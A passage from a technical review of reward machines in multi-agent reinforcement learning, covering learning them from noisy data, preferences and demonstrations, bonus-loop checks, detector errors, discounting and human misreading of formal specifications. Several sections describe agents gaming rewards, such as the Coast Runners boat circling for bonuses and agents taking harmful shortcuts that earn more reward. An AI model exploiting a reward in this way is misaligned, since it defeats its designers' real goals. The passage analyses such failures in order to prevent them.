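
Reuse also depends on choosing the right generalisation. The map in the second task had three green checkpoints, numbered 10, 11 and 12, so "any green checkpoint except 12" and "10 or 11" accept exactly the same traces. The two conditions would differ on a map with a fourth green checkpoint, but experience on the original map could not show which one the designer meant.

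### When rewards or events are noisy

A learner that demands an exact fit fails when rewards vary randomly. Suppose an agent sells the same ore twice after the same sequence of events and earns 0.95 the first time and 1.00 the second. An ordinary reward machine cannot output both amounts for the same sequence. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) instead lets each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. The learner is given a limit ε on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within ε of the expected one. When a trace breaks this rule, the learner first tries to shift the expected rewards and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then re-estimates the expected rewards from the traces so far.

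This method learned optimal behaviour in a mining task and a farming task, while the exact method of Xu and colleagues timed out trying to fit the noise with ever larger machines. A third method, which replayed each surprising sequence and averaged the rewards, was slower in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the same sequence rarely occurred again. Without noise, all three did equally well.

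The limit ε has to be accurate. Suppose gold earns between 0.9 and 1.1 and platinum between 1.0 and 1.2, so the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction. If the designer sets ε to 0.2, an expected reward of 1.05 fits every sale of either metal. The smallest machine then treats the two metals as equal, and the agent never learns that platinum is worth more.

Event detectors can also make mistakes, so a trace that seems to contradict the machine may just contain a wrong label. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner leave some traces unexplained. Each unexplained trace adds a penalty, which the learner weighs against making the machine more complicated. The learner looks for a new machine only when its predictions of success and failure have been poor on average over many episodes.

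Agents in an office grid had to visit a list of places in order, using detectors that were right 80% of the time. They learned lists of up to three places well, but did worse with four and much worse with five, because longer tasks produce fewer successful traces without errors. A method that treated every label as correct did well without noise but much worse with it. The new method still assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode succeeded.

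### Learning the events as well

All these methods start with named events. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the events and the automaton together from observations and rewards. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities for a fixed number of unnamed symbols. The automaton's transitions are also learned probabilities. If pⱼ is the probability of symbol j, Tⱼ is the transition table for that symbol, and q is the list of probabilities of the machine's states, then

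q′ = Σⱼ pⱼ (q Tⱼ).

If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a symbol that leads from u₀ to u₁, and 0.1 to one that leaves u₀ unchanged, a machine that was certainly in u₀ is now in u₁ with probability 0.9. Another table converts these probabilities into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network and both kinds of table so that predicted rewards match observed ones. A "temperature" setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the machine behaves more like an ordinary automaton. The agent's policy receives q as an extra input.

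The researchers tested this method on navigation tasks in which the agent observed either coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image. Agents using it generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially when they had to avoid certain items. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. But in every test, the researchers gave the learner the correct number of symbols, which a designer would often not know.

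Such a machine is harder to check than one with named events. A transition labelled "symbol 3" means little until someone works out which observations produce symbol 3, and these may not match any concept the designer has in mind. The researchers measured the agents' rewards, not whether people could understand the learned automata.

### Copying a faulty reward

Xu and colleagues prove that their method converges to the reward the environment actually gives, so if that reward is misspecified, the inferred machine will have the same error.

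Suppose the programmer of the rendezvous forgot the meeting and gave a reward of 1 whenever both agents were home. The trace "home" now earns 1, and the smallest machine has two states joined by one transition on "home". Anyone who knows the task can see that the machine lacks "meet", an error that might be hard to notice in the simulator's code. But the algorithm has no information about what the programmer intended. If the designer gave it the correct machine as a starting point, it would treat the trace "home" as a counterexample and replace the correct machine with the faulty one.

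The mistake is visible only if it affects the agent's traces. If the code also gave a reward after three meetings in a row, but no agent had tried this, the inferred machine might not show it. Further exploration could reveal it later, perhaps after the designer had approved the machine. The missing "2 off" transition poses the opposite problem, because someone reading the learned machine could not tell whether the reward ignored that event or the traces had never tested it.

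Tolerating noise adds another uncertainty, because a rare rule can look like an error. When Parac and colleagues set very low penalties for unexplained traces, the learner produced machines too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. The same preference for simplicity could remove either a rare mistake in the reward or a rare exception that the designer wanted.

### Learning from people's judgements

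People can correct a faulty reward if the labels come from their judgements instead of from that reward. A person who marks "home" as a failure and "meet, home" as a success gives the learner the information the programmer left out.

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, present an algorithm that asks a teacher which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. It treats the sequences' values as unknowns and records each answer as a constraint, such as "this sequence has a higher value than that one". It then proposes an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a sequence to which the automaton assigns the wrong value, along with the correct value. The algorithm provably finds the smallest correct automaton after a manageable number of questions. If the teacher can check only a sample of sequences,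 the result is approximately correct with high probability.

These guarantees require a teacher who can compare any two sequences and never gives contradictory answers. The experiments also used consistent teachers, so they do not show how human mistakes affect the method. In the rendezvous example, suppose someone wrongly labels the fourth trace, "meet, meet, home", as a failure. The labels are still consistent and a machine with three states still fits them, but it specifies a different goal because a second "meet" now leads from u₁ back to u₀. If the agents stay on the meeting square for two steps, the second step cancels the first.

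### Learning from demonstrations

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the machine from demonstrations, which show what someone does but not what reward they receive. If a demonstrator in the same place acts differently after two sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different machine states. A solver finds the smallest machine that sends such sequences to different states, and a second step finds rewards that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

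The researchers prove that this recovers a machine with the same optimal behaviour as the true one if the demonstrator's action probabilities are known after every event sequence up to a certain length. For a patrol task with 16 squares and four machine states, the proof requires a length of 16 × 4² = 256, but a length of 6 was enough in practice.

Different goals can still produce the same behaviour. In one task, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. After either success or failure, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted this behaviour. A machine with three states also fitted, because the robot acted the same way after success as after failure. An observer therefore could not tell from the demonstrations how bad the forbidden arrangement was.

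The proof also assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. If a person always takes a detour out of habit, the method looks for a reward that makes the detour worthwhile. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the event labels, so the learner has only the demonstrator's states and policy. The learner can request continuations of selected trajectories, which reduces the data it needs, but these show only what the demonstrator would do next, not whether the designer wants that behavior.

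## Which reward errors does an explicit automaton prevent or expose?

In the racing game Coast Runners, the goal is to finish a boat race as quickly as possible. A learning agent that also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). DeepMind (2020) uses it to show that extra rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based.

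This is an example of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent learns from. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor if the agent earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

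Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A reward that only approximates the goal therefore always leaves room for hacking. An automaton can help by letting the designer state a goal such as "meet, then go home" exactly, instead of approximating it with bonuses.

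### The bonus loop

Suppose the designer of the buttons task wants to give the agents earlier feedback and adds a bonus of 0.1 for every button press to the reward of 1 for finishing. Agent 1 is about to press the yellow button. It can then step off and back on, which earns another bonus every second step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, doing this forever is worth

0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

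If the team needs 20 steps to finish, the reward for finishing is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Even if the team also got all three button bonuses immediately, the total would be only 0.42, so the best policy is to press the yellow button forever.

The designer could raise the reward for finishing, but the amount needed depends on the map. If we ignore the bonuses for the other two buttons, the reward must exceed 3.5 if the team needs 20 steps and 28 if it needs 40. A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 5.0 and the original reward for finishing about 0.8.

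A reward machine can instead give a reward of 0.1 for each of the transitions "yellow", "green" and "red". The first press moves the machine to u₁, where another "yellow" has no effect. Staying at the button then brings no further reward, while finishing the task is worth at least another 0.12. This works at any distance, although the gain from finishing shrinks as the distance grows.

A bonus can change which solution is best even if the machine gives it only once. Suppose one route reaches the yellow button after 2 steps and finishes after 20, while another reaches it after 5 steps and finishes after 18. The second route is better for the task because it finishes sooner. If only the yellow button adds a bonus, the second route still has the higher discounted return when the bonus is 0.1 (0.21 versus 0.20). When the bonus is 0.2, the first route has the higher return (0.28 versus 0.27).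 Potential-based shaping avoids this because its extra rewards add up to the same total on every route.

### A condition on cycles

A reward machine can also contain a bonus loop. In the buttons machine, "2 on" leads from u₂ to u₃ when agent 2 steps onto the red button, and "2 off" leads back. If the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for "2 on" because it looks like progress, agent 2 can step on and off the button forever, which is again worth 0.53. Deleting the "2 off" transition would stop the loop, but the machine would then treat agent 2 as still on the button after it had left.

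The following condition rules out such loops: **the rewards around any cycle in the machine must not add up to more than 0.** Any run through the machine consists of a path that visits no state twice, plus some cycles. If no cycle has a positive total, the reward collected so far can never exceed B, the largest total on any path without a repeated state. The same limit applies with discounting. If rₜ is the reward at step t and Sₜ is the total up to and including step t, then

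r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = (1 − γ)(S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …).

The right side is a weighted average of the running totals, so it cannot exceed B either.

The designer can meet the condition by adding a penalty of 0.1 for "2 off". Stepping on and off forever is then worth about 0.05, slightly more than 0 because each bonus arrives before its penalty. But the machine has two transitions labelled "2 off". If the designer adds the penalty only to the one from u₃ to u₂, agent 2 can still collect bonuses by switching the machine between u₄ and u₅ while agent 3 stands on the button. This is easy to overlook in the diagram, but the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect such a cycle in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions.

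Finding the machine's highest-reward plan would not reveal the problem. Camacho and colleagues solve the machine as a small decision problem in which every event takes one step. With the original bonus and no charge, the plan "2 on, 3 on, red, goal" is worth 0.1 + 0.9³, or about 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the loop. On the map, reaching the goal takes much longer, so the loop is worth more.

Neary and colleagues' task completion machines always meet the condition, because they give reward only on entering a final state, which no transition leaves. The extra clause in Camacho and colleagues' coffee formula removes a cycle that would keep giving reward after the delivery.

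Some tasks need a rewarding cycle, such as running as many laps as possible. A program can find the rewarding cycles, but the designer has to decide which are intended.

### Wrong order and unfinished tasks

Because an event without a transition has no effect, steps done in the wrong order earn nothing unless the designer allows that order. The transition table also shows which cases the designer may have overlooked. The buttons machine has seven non-final states and eight events, and 12 of the 56 combinations have a transition. A designer can check whether the event should have no effect in each of the other 44. In the generator task, for example, starting the generator during the flood needs a transition to an unsafe state.

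A program can test whether the machine rewards an unfinished task. To check that the rendezvous team has to meet, it removes every transition labelled "meet" and looks for a path from the initial state to a final state. The correct machine has no such path. If the designer forgot the meeting, the program finds the path "home", a trace that earns the reward without a meeting.

For more complicated requirements, the designer can write a second automaton that accepts only permitted traces. The program then searches for a trace that the reward machine rewards and the second automaton rejects. None of this requires a map or training. The same search is much harder when the reward is ordinary program code, which may have far more possible states. But the designer still has to think of each requirement, and someone who forgets the meeting when writing the reward machine may also forget to test for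 it.

### Agents whose rewards conflict with the team's goal

When each agent has its own reward, an agent may earn that reward in a way that keeps the team from finishing the task. The bisimilarity test compares the team machine with all the local machines running in parallel, and can find many of these conflicts before training.

In the five-square rendezvous, the agents start on their home squares, have to meet in the middle and then return. The events are "meet", "1 home" and "2 home", and the agents may return in either order. If the designer leaves "meet" out of agent 2's event set, projection reduces agent 2's local task to "2 home". Agent 2 starts at home, so it earns its reward without going to the meeting.

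The test searches through combinations of machine states, starting with the shortest traces, until one side is complete and the other is not:

| Trace | Team machine | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for "meet" | Waits for "meet" | Waits for "2 home" |
| 2 home | No transition, so the trace fails | Waits for "meet" | Complete |
| 2 home, meet | Failed | Waits for "1 home" | Complete |
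| 2 home, meet, 1 home | Failed | Complete | Complete |

The last trace is a counterexample because both agents have earned their rewards, but agent 2 has not returned from the meeting. Agent 2's machine finished before the meeting took place, which suggests adding "meet" to agent 2's event set. With that change, the search checks every combination and finds no mismatch. For the generator task, the same search returns "door, generator, pipe".

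Neary and colleagues suggest using the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this test. Their paper and the one by Corazza and colleagues both describe the test as giving only a pass or a fail. But Corazza and colleagues point out that a failure always comes from traces that the two sides reward differently, so a program that records how it reached each combination can report one such trace. The test assumes that the team machine is correct, so if that machine leaves out the meeting, the local machines can still pass.

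### How experts design rewards

These checks show which errors software can find in an automaton, but not how often designers make them. Studies of reward design suggest that mistakes are common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that for all eight publications whose authors described their design process, they had trained an agent and adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers it examined closely fully described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length.

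In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 reinforcement learning experts design a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

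A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added other rewards to guide the agent. 53% submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite corners. The reward needed to break the bonus loop also depends on distance.

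One expert gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for every step on which it was both. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent had only about a 39% chance of reaching food nine steps away before it became thirsty. Another expert explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. The agent did stay at the water when the food was far away.

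Booth and colleagues think the main cause was that most experts scored how good each situation was, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. A cycle check addresses this, because it would have listed "stay at the water" as a cycle that gives a reward of 0.3 per step. It would also have listed staying fed, which is what the agent is supposed to do, so the expert would still have had to notice that one of the two was a mistake.

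Trial and error also led experts to tune their rewards to a particular algorithm. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. The study covers one simple task with a single agent, and none of the experts used an automaton.

Language models now automate this process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward as program code, trains a policy with it and revises the code. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that earned similar rewards for "walking" or "crawling" by hopping backwards or rocking in place. These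 policies were not trained, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. An automaton whose only event was "moved forward" would have the same fault.

### Do automata help people state goals correctly?

The most relevant recent comparison is *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), which gave Minecraft agents instructions such as to collect diamonds but sleep at night. Its system learned one automaton for the task and another for the restriction, using a language model's answers and the results of trying the automaton out. It then combined the two so that the restriction applied at every step. The paper compares this system with two others in which a language model writes program code, each with and without an added check that the agent sleeps at night.

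Chen and colleagues' system found a diamond and obeyed the restriction in all five trials. None of the four versions with program code did both in any of their five trials. The added check ran only when a piece of code finished, so an agent could keep working after nightfall until then.

The result suggests that an automaton can make it harder to lose track of a restriction. It does not show that people write better rewards with automata, because no person designed these automata, and they controlled the agent's actions instead of rewarding them. Chen and colleagues also warn that the system may leave out an event that the instruction depends on. The automaton can then accept behaviour that meets only part of the instruction.

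*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) compared hand-made rewards with numerical rewards derived from temporal-logic formulas on robot tasks such as placing toast. The robot learned better policies, and learned them faster, with the formula-based rewards. But a reward may produce better results because it is easier to learn from, not only because it states the goal more accurately.

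Evidence on whether people can read formal goals is discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether temporal-logic specifications would guarantee a win in capture the flag. Participants chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid", and averaged 45% accuracy. They tended to answer "valid", so they did well on valid specifications but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

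The participants did not see reward machines, and a small diagram with familiar event names may be easier to understand. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on a designer's approval of a diagram. If people tend to accept what they are shown, a program that searches for a counterexample is more useful than inspecting the machine again.

Writing formal goals is also difficult. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), most participants disagreed that their own formal specification captured the object arrangement they had intended. Specifications that software inferred from demonstrations were more reliable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) asks people only to label traces and answer questions in plain language, instead of writing formulas.

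People can also check rewards without an automaton. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's preferences. The score can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants, and a designer who judges example traces by hand faces the same problem.

No controlled study appears to have had some people write reward machines and others write ordinary rewards for the same team task. Neary and colleagues compared learning methods on tasks they had already specified. They measured how soon the agents completed each task, so their experiments cannot show whether using reward machines reduces mistakes in specifying it. Corazza and colleagues call designing reward machines "error-prone and time-consuming" and warn that changing one by hand can alter the optimal policy.

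Faster learning could still prevent some mistakes indirectly. Designers add bonuses partly because agents learn slowly from a reward that comes only at the end. If agents can learn from the stages of a reward machine, designers have less reason to add bonuses. But the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues added them even though the agent could learn without them, so faster learning may not be enough to stop designers from doing so.

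## Which errors remain when the goal is written as an automaton?

The checks in the previous section cover only the automaton, so they miss mistakes outside it. A correct machine may receive false events, or no event when something harmful happens. The discount factor can lead agents to take risks that the designer would reject, and people who approve the machine may misread it. The machine itself can also be wrong, as earlier sections showed. It may forbid solutions that the goal allows, copy an error from an observed reward, or be used for a goal that no finite automaton can express.

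### False events

A reward machine responds to the labelling function's output, whether or not the event happened. Suppose a camera detects whether the two-agent rendezvous team has met. On a grid with 100 squares, two agents have 10,000 joint positions. If the camera wrongly outputs "meet" for just one joint position, a test on 1,000 random positions has about a 10% chance of finding the mistake. But if that position lies on a shortcut, the agents can get their reward sooner by going there instead of meeting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, finishing in 12 steps instead of 20 raises the discounted reward from 0.12 to 0.28, so learning steers the team towards the camera's error. The bisimilarity test cannot detect this error because it compares traces of events without checking them against the environment.

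False events can distort the reward during training. They can also mislead the agent about the machine's current state, which it uses to choose its actions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the second effect in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Their agents received correct rewards during training but had to infer the machine's state from unreliable detectors.

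The researchers compared three ways of doing this. Naive tracking assumes the detector's most likely answer is correct. Independent updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every detector output as independent evidence. Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to predict the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated observations of the same thing share the same error.

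In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. One cell contains pyrite, although the robot gives it a 60% chance of being gold. With naive tracking, the robot typically dug there and went straight to the depot. With independent updating, it dug in the same cell repeatedly, because this method treats each dig as a separate chance of finding gold. If a cell starts with a 30% chance of containing gold, for example, the robot calculates a 51% chance of having gold after two digs, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging there again doesn't raise the chance. With temporal dependency modelling, the robot dug in several different cells.

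In another task, a car has to fetch a package and return home without running a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so naive tracking never counts this as a violation. The car learned to reverse through the intersection even when the light was red, whereas with either of the other methods it waited for green.

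Independent updating failed in a third task, where a robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already. The robot learns nothing about the chores until it enters the kitchen, but independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as another one-third chance that each chore has been done. After ten steps, it puts the probability for each chore at 98%. The robot wandered outside the kitchen and never cleaned it. Naive tracking worked here because it assumed that the chores were not done, which gave the robot a reason to go in.

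Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as perfect labels in all four environments, averaged over eight runs. In the gold task, the researchers wrote the rule about repeated digs by hand. In the other three, the method needed training data that included the true machine state for that task. The researchers collected 2,000 episodes for each from an agent acting at random, and they warn that such data may contain few examples of rare transitions. In many tasks, rare transitions are the accidents the designer most wants the agent to recognise.

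### When the reward also depends on the detector

Parac, Ardon and colleagues, whose RM-VLM method uses a vision-language model to label events, tested the harder case in which the reward itself comes from unreliable labels. They started with correct labels for two grid tasks and flipped each label at random with a fixed probability, both in training and in evaluation. They judged success by the true events. In the task of visiting six objects in a set order of colours, small error rates had large effects:

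| Labels flipped | Episodes in which naive tracking goes wrong | Success with naive tracking | Success with probabilities and known constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

The constraints help because some labels make no sense on their own. Every object on this grid has both a colour and a shape, so a detector that outputs "red" without a shape has probably made a mistake. In the worked example, the agent still puts the probability that it has not reached a red object at 94%. Without such constraints, keeping probabilities worked worse than naive tracking on this task, and success fell to zero once 2% of the labels were wrong.

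This method also needs an estimate of how often the detector errs. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate made little difference when 2% of labels were wrong, but it kept the agent from learning the task at all when 5% were wrong.

The experiment had only one agent. As a rough estimate for teams, suppose three agents each track such a machine naively and make independent errors. Even with 0.5% of labels flipped, all three machines would stay in the right state in only 0.85³, or 61%, of episodes.

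A correct reward machine may not be the best one to use with a poor detector. Parac and colleagues found this when they learned reward machines from noisy events. In their worked example, an agent on an empty square assigns a 0.02% probability to being at the coffee machine. If it adds this up over a 500-step episode, it ends with an estimated probability of about 10% that it has coffee, even if it never went near the coffee machine. When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned reward machine did better than agents with the correct hand-made one. The learned one built up a false probability of success more slowly, so fewer episodes ended too early.

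In a further test, the researchers replaced the artificial noise with sensors trained on 1,000 random episodes. Even agents with the correct machine then fell short of the best performance. The researchers rated the sensors by their F1 score, which counts both false alarms and missed events and is 1 for a perfect sensor. The coffee sensor averaged 0.94, but the sensor for decorations, which the agent must avoid breaking, averaged only 0.59.

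### False and lost reports in a team

In Neary and colleagues' method, all the agents that share an event have to confirm it. This makes false alarms less likely but missed events more likely.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 each need a sensor to recognise that they are on the red button. Each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of steps when its agent is elsewhere and misses the button in 10% of steps when its agent is on it. A single sensor would almost certainly give at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, both sensors give a false alarm together in only 0.01% of steps, so the chance of a false confirmation in 1,000 steps is about 10%. When both agents are on the button, they recognise it together in 81% of steps. Missing it in the other 19% does little harm, because the agents can stay where they are and try again. If the event lasted only one step, such as a ball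 passing through a gate, the team would miss 19% of occurrences and couldn't try again.

A second agent's confirmation is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Robots that run the same image-recognition model may all mistake the same patch of red paint for the button and then confirm each other's error. If their errors always coincide, a second confirmation adds no information.

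A lost message can leave the local machines in states that don't match. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both confirm the yellow button, but the last message reaches only agent 1. Agent 1's machine moves on and waits for "red", while agent 2's machine still waits for "yellow". Agent 1 no longer outputs "yellow", so agent 2 never receives the confirmation and never crosses the region, although it is already open. The theorem about valid decompositions does not cover this case, because it assumes that the machines move together. The agents could resend messages until their teammates acknowledge them, or regularly compare machine states. Here a comparison would be enough, since agent 1's machine waits for "red" only after someone has pressed yellow.

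Separate training does not prepare agents for such faults. During this training, an agent's reward machine treats every simulated confirmation as true, so the agent never experiences a false report. A designer could include some false signals in training so that the agent learns what to do when a region is still closed after a confirmation.

### Harm without an event

The buttons machine has eight events, none of which records a collision or any other damage. If two episodes produce the same events at the same times, the team earns the same reward in both, whatever else happened. Suppose agent 1 can finish the task in 20 steps, or in 18 if it drives through a shelf of glassware. With γ = 0.9, the team's discounted reward is 0.15 if the agent drives through the shelf and 0.12 if it doesn't, so the optimal policy is to drive through it.

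Robot evaluations can have the same gap. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) point out in *SPECOLA* that a success rate shows whether a robot completed its task, but not which requirements it violated along the way or whether the success lasted. Their tool lets researchers write requirements in signal temporal logic, a logic for measured quantities such as distance or speed. As the robot acts in a simulator, the tool calculates how close the robot comes to violating each requirement. It works with nine simulation environments and benchmarks.

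Such a monitor can reveal a harm that the reward machine omits, especially if someone other than the reward's designer writes the requirements. But it checks only the requirements that somebody thought of, and it needs access to the relevant quantities in the simulator.

Once the designer knows about a harm, they can add an event for it. This is easy with one agent, since the event simply leads from every unfinished state to a failure state. With a team, the new event also affects how the task divides. Suppose the designer adds such a "collision" event to the buttons machine but leaves it out of agent 3's event set. Projection merges any two states joined by an event that the agent cannot read, so all seven unfinished states merge with the failure state. The final state merges with them too, because agent 3 cannot read "goal" either. Agent 3's local machine now has a single state, which is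 final, so agent 3 counts as having completed its task before it moves.

The bisimilarity test detects this mistake. The trace yellow, green, 2 on, red, goal would complete all three local tasks, although agent 3 never stepped on the red button. To pass the test, the designer has to put "collision" in every agent's event set, so each agent must find out about every collision, even one between teammates it cannot see. Even then, agents 2 and 3 earn their reward when the team activates the red button, so a later collision does not reduce their reward.

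### Speed and reliability

A designer may intend "complete the task" to mean "complete it as reliably as possible", but discounting also rewards speed. Suppose the rendezvous team can use a narrow corridor or a detour. In the corridor, the agents get stuck in 30% of episodes and otherwise finish in 10 steps. On the detour, they always finish in 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the expected rewards are

corridor: 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.24
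detour: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The optimal policy takes the corridor and fails in three episodes out of ten. The reward machine's diagram does not show this preference because the discount factor is not part of the machine.

In general, a shortcut that saves d steps and succeeds with probability p is better than a certain success if p is greater than γᵈ. The discount factor therefore sets how much risk the agents should accept to save time:

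| Discount factor | Largest risk of failure worth taking to save 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 0.97 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1% |

Neary and colleagues used 0.9 in their experiments. Li and colleagues used the other three values, one in each of their larger environments. So the same automaton could encourage very different behaviour in different experiments.

The best response is to choose a discount factor close to 1. Yalcinkaya and colleagues proved that as the discount factor approaches 1, the best discounted return approaches the highest possible probability of success. In the example, the team prefers the detour at any value above 0.965. But the theorem only describes a limit, so it doesn't establish which value is close enough for a particular task.

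If an episode lasts at most T steps, a discount factor of γ multiplies the reward for a success by at least γᵀ, so the policy with the highest discounted return succeeds at least γᵀ times as often as the most reliable policy. In Neary and colleagues' experiments, episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. At that length, this bound is practically zero for a discount factor of 0.9. To guarantee 95% of the best success rate, the designer would need a factor of about 0.99995.

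A discount factor this high gives the agents little reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9999, finishing after 20 steps is worth 0.998 and finishing after 200 steps is worth 0.980, a difference that random variation in training can easily hide. If both speed and reliability matter, the designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The table helps with this decision because it is easier to judge whether saving ten steps is worth a 1% risk than whether 0.999 is a good discount factor.

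Training each agent alone can teach it to take risks that don't help the team. While an agent practises the rendezvous, simulated confirmations arrive at the same rate no matter when it reaches the meeting square, so arriving ten steps earlier means finishing ten steps earlier. In the real team, the agent has to wait for the slowest member. Suppose two of three agents each learn a shortcut with a 10% risk of failure, while the third has no shortcut and arrives last anyway. If the failures are independent, the team fails in 19% of episodes and finishes no sooner.

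### People who misread the goal

Researchers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can understand them. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested it by asking people other than the authors to interpret the specifications.

The 45% accuracy in their own capture-the-flag experiment was not far above the one third expected from random guessing among the three possible answers. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and within this range the longer ones were not significantly harder.

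Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a single losing plan makes a specification invalid. Someone checking the two agents' local tasks in the generator example might make the same mistake. They might see that the sequence "pipe, door, generator" works and approve the split without considering "door, generator, pipe".

Even the 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a colleague could not use their confidence to decide which of their judgements to check again.

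To find out what people get wrong in temporal logic, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students from three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew temporal logic. The project began after a speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic and nobody in the audience noticed, though some of them knew the subject. Both groups made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. When translating English into logic, students in the second survey were wrong 47% of the time and researchers 28%. When translating logic into English, students were wrong 23% of the time and researchers 15%.

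The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose a designer wants all agents to stop whenever an alarm is on, but writes only "if the alarm is on, all agents stop". In temporal logic, a formula without "always" or another operator about time applies only to the first step. If the alarm is off at that step, the formula is true whatever the agents do later. Translation software would correctly turn this formula into an automaton that ignores every later alarm.

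Many people also misunderstood "until". The formula "agent 1 holds the door until agent 2 is through" is true only if agent 2 eventually comes through. About half of the students in the second survey gave at least one answer that treated such a formula as true even if the second part never happens. A designer who made this mistake might use "until" for a rule that agent 1 should follow whether or not agent 2 comes through. If agent 2 then took another route, agent 1 would hold the door for the whole episode and earn nothing.

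Example traces can expose both mistakes. A designer who runs a trace with a late alarm through the machine will find that agents may keep moving. Siu and colleagues recommend showing examples alongside a specification, and asking people to pick the right specification from several instead of judging a single one. They reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found that participants in that earlier study judged individual traces more accurately than their own participants judged whole specifications. The comparison is uneven because the earlier participants had training in temporal logic and chose between two answers instead of three. Participants in both studies had more trouble recognising violations than matches.

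Neither study used state diagrams, so the error rates for reward machines could be lower. But designers who generate a machine from a formula still face these difficulties, and the diagram helps only if they compare it with the goal, not just with the formula.

### Beyond small grids

Most of the team experiments used small grids where the researchers defined the events and the simulator reported them without error. The experiments with WaterWorld, delivery drones and Italian regions went beyond such grids but were also simulations.

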